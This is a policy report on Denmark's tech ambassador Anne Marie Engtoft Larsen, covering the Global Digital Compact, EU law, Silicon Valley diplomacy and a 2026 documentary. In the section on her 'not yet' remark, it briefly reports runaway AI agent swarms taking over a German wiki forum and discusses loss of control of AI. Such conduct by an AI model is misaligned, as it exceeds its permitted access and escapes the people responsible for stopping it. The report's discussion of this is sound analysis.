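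UN members adopted the Compact in September 2024. It calls for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. Two other passages are close to her concerns of 2023. The Compact counts open AI models among digital public goods, and it commits states to retraining workers affected by automation, as the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, notes. But it bans no use of AI, and the Washington think tank CEPA points out that it isn't binding. "North star" is therefore a fair description, since the Compact gives diplomats a direction that governments don't have to follow.

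According to the record of the talks, other Danes spoke for Denmark. At a 2023 session on AI, Rendtorff-Smith called for regulation of everyone who develops, deploys or uses the technology (*Global Digital Compact deep dive on AI and emerging technologies*). That goes further than Engtoft Larsen's division by use because it starts with the developers.

In *Ambassadorial level GDC meeting on rev2*, Lassen spoke in 2024 as Denmark's ambassador to the UN. She wanted AI governance to be based on international law and human rights. She was interested in the scientific panel but did not endorse it.

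Engtoft Larsen may have helped prepare these positions. Her biography for Singapore International Cyber Week credits her with leading Danish efforts in global technology governance, and Techritory's *Nikolaj Munch Andersen* describes a chief AI adviser in her office who worked on multilateral talks. No document found for this report shows that she negotiated the text herself.

No record has turned up of her taking part in the international AI summits either. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how their focus moved from safety at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023 to the adoption of AI in Paris in February 2025. Denmark did not sign the Bletchley declaration, but 28 other countries and the EU did. When the series reached New Delhi in 2026, NDTV interviewed Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, for *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored*.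 Small EU states often leave such meetings to the EU, so the lack of a record is little evidence of how interested Engtoft Larsen was in them.

### Can the law keep up?

Radsch doubted that Europe's careful procedure could keep pace with AI. Governments hadn't yet worked out how to regulate social media, she said, and companies were already building the new models into their services. Engtoft Larsen replied that technology "still, not yet at least, does not move by itself". A person decides, she said, whether a patient talks to a doctor or to ChatGPT. She rejected the comparison of technology to a train going 250 miles an hour that people must either board or watch go by.

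Her reply is convincing about public services, because a Danish municipality can decline to let a chatbot handle benefit claims. Her argument is weaker about AI development, where the people deciding mostly work for American companies and compete with one another. Humans make each of these decisions, but governments may still be unable to coordinate them in time.

Italy's restrictions on ChatGPT, which Radsch had mentioned as a sign of disorder, offer some support for Engtoft Larsen's view. They show that regulators can move quickly when a suitable law already exists. The Italian data protection authority used the GDPR to act within months of the product's release, and OpenAI restored the service in late April 2023 after adding privacy information and age checks.

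New laws take longer. In *Updating diplomacy*, an undated essay from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, Engtoft Larsen wrote that "we cannot wait 8, 10 or 15 years" to decide how technology should shape democracy. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its main duties for high-risk AI will begin more than six and a half years after that, and those for AI inside products more than seven. If Europe doesn't postpone them again, both will begin just within her eight-year limit. The rules for general-purpose models came much faster, less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

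Most of the dangers she named in 2023 came from people using AI badly. She said deepfakes were getting "really close to what looks like the truth". She also said authoritarian governments were using surveillance technology against their citizens, and she feared facial recognition would help them suppress more people. She wanted machines to take over physically punishing work but not the jobs through which young people enter adult life. She also worried about decisions that nobody could explain. Radsch recalled that Engtoft Larsen had spoken of "mind reading" at a technology camp earlier that year, but Engtoft Larsen didn't return to it in the interview.

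No statement by her has been found on losing control of advanced AI, where systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot reliably stop them. Her phrase "Not yet at least" is the only hint that she had considered it. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador lists media appearances up to September 2023 in *TechPlomacy in the news*, and none of the titles suggests the subject. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs came a little closer to it in its 2024 strategy, which mentions "short- and long-term systemic risks" of AI but does not explain the long-term ones.

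Her "not yet" now looks less secure. On 7 September 2026, Computerworld reported that OpenAI had acknowledged another case of runaway AI agents, swarms of which had taken over an obscure German wiki forum. Her distinction between warehouses and welfare offices doesn't help much with such cases, because it assumes that somebody has chosen how the AI is used. The EU's rules for the most powerful models are more relevant. The accompanying code of practice, published in 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers who sign it must assess.

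## What can a diplomat obtain from technology companies?

A diplomat can obtain less from technology companies than a lawmaker can, according to Jovan Kurbalija, a former diplomat who directs DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats and studies digital policy. He told Euronews in 2024 that "Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with the tech companies" because the EU is responsible for that.

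On the law, Kurbalija is mostly right. The EU and its member states share the power to regulate the single market, but once the EU has legislated on a subject, no member state may pass a conflicting law. Denmark helps to write EU laws as one of 27 governments. Most EU laws need the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, and Denmark has a little over 1 percent of that population. Denmark also has little control over enforcement. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and the developers of general-purpose AI models, and Ireland's data protection authority leads the main privacy cases against Google, Meta and Apple, whose European headquarters are in Ireland.

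Kurbalija allowed one exception, cybersecurity, arguing that the EU's Lisbon Treaty leaves it to the member states. This overstates Denmark's authority. The treaty reserves national security to the member states, but the EU has still passed cybersecurity laws for companies and products. Denmark decides how its intelligence services protect the state, while EU law sets the security requirements for phones sold there.

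A fair answer to Kurbalija is that making rules isn't a diplomat's job. A diplomat can find out what a company is building, ask it for something that no law requires, and look for other governments that want the same. In 2023 Engtoft Larsen described her work as what Denmark does until the law is ready, and the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the office's dealings with companies as "raising issues, sharing concerns, and building relationships". Success in this work is harder to recognise than the passage of a law, because a company that changes its conduct after a meeting may have been planning to do so anyway.

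### Getting through the door

Some of the better evidence for the reply comes from a paper by Kurbalija's own organisation. *Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area* (Ittelson and Rauchbauer, 2023) draws on interviews with 37 tech diplomats and their counterparts in companies. The companies attributed the Danish model's success partly to its having a "face" and a single point of contact with the government. They often struggled to find the right official in other countries.

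The companies praised this convenience but also had complaints. They said that some tech diplomats had little influence in their own capitals, and that some acted like "influencers" for government policy instead of discussing it. Some companies saw governments mainly as customers and hesitated to talk about policy. The diplomats found that company structures were hard to understand and could change without notice. At times they went through American officials or their own embassies to reach the right person. The study leans towards people who believe in tech diplomacy, since its partners included Swissnex, the Swiss government's network for science and technology.

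The evidence on Denmark's access to senior people is mixed. DIIS concluded that a lack of access to the companies' leaders had damaged Denmark's original ambitions. In August 2021, according to a press list from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, the newspaper Politiken ran a headline in which the tech giants assured Denmark that they listened when it spoke, "all the way up to the top", though companies have every reason to tell a newspaper this.

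Danish diplomats gave the US Congress much of the credit for their access to technology companies. Eggeling (2024), in *Fieldnotes from the Bay*, recounts a visit to their Palo Alto office, which then had five diplomats and two interns. The staff described Mark Zuckerberg's first appearance before Congress, in 2018, as a turning point because it was followed by a realisation that the industry's reputation could be damaged. If they are right, fear of American lawmakers did more than Danish persuasion to improve access. Even so, Klynge was still complaining about the companies when he left two years later, so access can't have improved very much.

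### Four efforts and what came of them

Engtoft Larsen's office published targets. Her essay *Updating diplomacy* mentions 21 public performance indicators for the first strategy, and the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs has a web page of results for 2021 to 2023. Few diplomats publish that much. But the figures the ministry now displays, such as more than 200 partners in its democracy initiative and more than 30 countries at an annual retreat, measure participation and don't show that any company changed what it did.

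The clearest case of Denmark asking companies for something only they could give concerns the Greenlandic language. Engtoft Larsen told Radsch in April 2023, in the interview published by Hendrix, that Denmark had "worked with a couple of the big platforms" on the language and that it was a very big priority. She did not name the platforms or mention anything they had agreed to. In June 2024 Google added 110 languages to its translation service, including Greenlandic and Faroese. The number of languages suggests that Google was following its own programme more than responding to Denmark.

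She also told Euronews in 2024 that her office worked on partnerships against gender-based violence online. These almost certainly included the Global Partnership for Action on Gender-Based Online Harassment and Abuse, which Denmark and the United States launched in March 2022 with Australia, Britain, South Korea and Sweden. Its members are governments, which can coordinate policy, fund research and jointly put pressure on platforms, but no platform is known to have changed its practices because of the partnership.

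Her work with Washington on spyware, software that secretly reads the contents of a phone, had a more concrete result. Engtoft Larsen travelled to Washington for the Summit for Democracy in March 2023. During the summit, on 30 March, Denmark, the United States and nine other governments promised to control their own use of commercial spyware, keep their exports from likely abusers and share information. This is a real commitment, but again one between governments. It required nothing of Big Tech, which had its own reasons to oppose spyware. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, had been suing the Israeli spyware company NSO Group since 2019 for breaking into WhatsApp users' phones.

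Engtoft Larsen told Radsch that the Danish digital minister would come to Silicon Valley about a month later to tell the developers of new AI models what Denmark expected of them. No record has turned up of what the minister obtained, or of any agreement between Engtoft Larsen's office and an AI company. The strategy she was then carrying out barely mentioned AI. Ittelson and Rauchbauer counted certain terms in six countries' digital foreign policy strategies and found "artificial intelligence" once in Denmark's and 55 times in Britain's.

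Britain has since shown that a government can get substantial cooperation from AI companies without a law. Since 2024, its AI Security Institute has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The institute's staff can find dangerous faults in a model, which the companies want to know about. Denmark's 2024 strategy, by contrast, provided for one AI specialist in the tech ambassador's office.

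Confidential diplomacy may have achieved more than this record suggests. A company that fixed a problem after a call from the embassy in Palo Alto would rarely announce it, and the embassy might prefer to keep quiet so that the company would keep taking its calls. But Danish voters can't credit results they never hear about, and the results outsiders can check are mostly promises by other governments.

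### Who copied Denmark

Other countries followed, though fewer than a common figure implies. Euronews reported that 63 countries were present in Silicon Valley, including 24 of the 27 EU members, and attributed the number to DiploFoundation's 2023 study. The study's figure is 63 "government institutions", a count taken from the innovation firm Mind the Bridge, and one country can have several. The 24 EU members are those with a consulate general or an honorary consulate. An honorary consul is usually a local resident who does the job part-time and may never discuss content moderation.

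Eggeling more usefully estimates that close to forty foreign governments and organisations have opened a technology office on the West Coast or told part of a consulate to focus on technology. Most didn't copy the Danish post. Austria and Brazil, for example, added technology to the work of their consuls general. Kurbalija told Euronews that Japan concentrates on trade and Switzerland uses Swissnex for academic and scientific exchange. The Danish post's political mandate and title are still unusual.

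The most important newcomer was the EU, which opened an office in San Francisco in September 2022. In a Politiken headline that month, the Danish tech ambassador claimed that it was "actually Denmark" that had laid the groundwork. Denmark had five years' experience by then, so the claim is plausible, but no known EU source confirms it.

If Engtoft Larsen was right, this may be the most lasting result of Danish tech diplomacy, and it also partly answers Kurbalija's objection. The EU can speak to companies about rules it writes and enforces. Its key staff in San Francisco, who rent a corner of the Irish consulate, come from the Commission department responsible for digital policy, whereas the diplomatic service staffs the EU's other missions.

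Yet they told Eggeling that they spent more time travelling to Sacramento, the state capital, than to the headquarters of Big Tech. There they met legislators who were drafting digital laws of their own, including one on AI. The Danes in Palo Alto also told Eggeling that they approached local politicians. Diplomats who want to influence an American company apparently find it worthwhile to talk to the people who can regulate it.

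### What scholars make of it

People involved in Denmark's tech diplomacy were the first to make the case for it. In *Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard (2020) argued that fast-moving technology and the influence of multinational companies had created a "diplomatic deficit", which Denmark's ambassador was meant to fill. Klynge had held the post himself, so the article is best read as a statement of the post's purpose.

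In *Technological Diplomacy and the International Positioning of Small States*, Leonov (2026) treats Denmark as the prime example of a small country that uses tech diplomacy to raise its standing in the world. Leonov teaches at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, and has no obvious reason to flatter a NATO member. The view is well supported, since Denmark and Australia together lead the global network of cyber and tech ambassadors. But a country of six million can have standing among governments and be a respected host of conferences without changing what Google and other technology companies do.

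The sharpest criticism is of tech diplomacy itself. In *Techplomacy*, a conference paper on the Danish and French posts, Marzouki (2021) asks whether it is merely a new practice or the latest form of neoliberalism, in which governments acknowledge platforms as states in their own right. Marcussen made a similar complaint in 2017, but Marzouki puts more emphasis on what democracy might lose. The shortage of results counts against the stronger version of this criticism, because a company that had gained the standing of a state would presumably have shown more interest in the ambassador.

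Eggeling leaves the matter open. Diplomats who deal with the public are used to explaining themselves, but technology companies are "often even more secretive and closed than diplomatic institutions", so Eggeling doubts that the familiar idea of public diplomacy fits Silicon Valley and asks who holds authority there. Most studies of these offices have come from think tanks and diplomatic training institutes, which helps explain why the research describes the offices far more than it measures their results.

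### Ice cream from Meta

Susanne Kovács's 93-minute documentary *Techplomacy* follows Engtoft Larsen over five years and gives a rare view of the meetings. It premiered on 13 March 2026 at CPH:DOX, the Copenhagen documentary festival, where it was nominated for the F:ACT Award, according to CPH:DOX's *Susanne Kovacs*.

*ZFF 2026*, Berkati's (2026) review from the Zurich Film Festival, describes a video call during the pandemic in which Engtoft Larsen sets out a political agenda to Meta. The company's representative politely addresses her as "ambassador", then changes the subject to ice cream and virtual reality headsets. Berkati thinks Meta was taking Engtoft Larsen for a fool. The scene shows that a company can be polite to a diplomat without conceding anything. But it is one call from early in her term, chosen by a film-maker telling a David and Goliath story, and can't represent six years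 of meetings.

Berkati sympathises with the ambassador but thinks the balance of power shifts only when European law arrives, a view close to Kurbalija's. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act and 10 percent under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The production company, Good Company Pictures, overstates what a Danish diplomat can do when it writes that Engtoft Larsen "aims to create regulation" to limit the companies' power.

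Others in the film are blunter than she can be. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, believes that democracy will not survive the system the platforms have created. The Danish doctor Imran Rashid is angry with governments, which he accuses of leaving families alone with the problem for fifteen years.

Engtoft Larsen brings up the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who warned governments about the atomic bomb. The comparison is not very encouraging, because Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was used, and neither took his advice.

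No interview has been found in which she discusses the film or judges her own results. Her most confident verdict dates from December 2020, about two months into the job, when the Danish site IT Watch reported in a headline that she thought Silicon Valley had "understood the message".

### When Washington takes the companies' side

Donald Trump's presidency threatens the coalitions more than it threatens European law, because Denmark had built the most important of them with the United States. In 2025 the American immigration agency revived a contract with the spyware maker Paragon that the Biden administration had suspended. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, including Denmark's, that defends human rights on the internet. Only the EU can repeal European law, although American pressure may make it enforce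 the law less firmly. The Danish Film Institute therefore goes too far when it warns in its synopsis that under Trump "all progress is at risk of being wiped out".

The companies' position has also changed. *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace?* (2026), a study by the Dutch foreign policy institute Clingendael, describes a small network of American technology leaders who have moved from lobbying the government to working inside it and regard democratic oversight as an obstacle. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would work with Trump to push back against governments that, in his words, were going after American companies.

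This undermines an assumption behind the Danish post. Samuelsen had sent an ambassador to the companies because he thought they acted much like nations in international affairs. But when they had a serious dispute with Europe, they turned to the United States for protection. A Danish complaint about a platform can now become a dispute with the White House, which the Danish embassy in Washington is better placed to handle than an office of seven people in Palo Alto.

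For Denmark, the quarrel was also about Greenland. In January 2026 Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs over his demand for the island. He dropped the threat on 21 January in Davos, the same day that Engtoft Larsen spoke there about European technology. No statement by her on the dispute has turned up, and a serving diplomat would normally leave the subject to the foreign minister. But the dispute gave some of her older requests a second purpose. In 2023 moderators who could read Danish and Greenlandic were a service to a small market, and after Trump's demand they were also a defence against foreign attempts to sway Greenlanders.

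Denmark also has leverage that needs no new EU law. The companies have said they see governments as customers, and customers can switch suppliers. In June 2025 the Danish digital ministry, under Caroline Stage Olsen, announced that it would begin replacing Microsoft's office software with LibreOffice, a free alternative. The decision was the ministry's, not the tech ambassador's. Losing one small ministry would matter little to Microsoft, but it would want to keep the Danish public sector as a whole.
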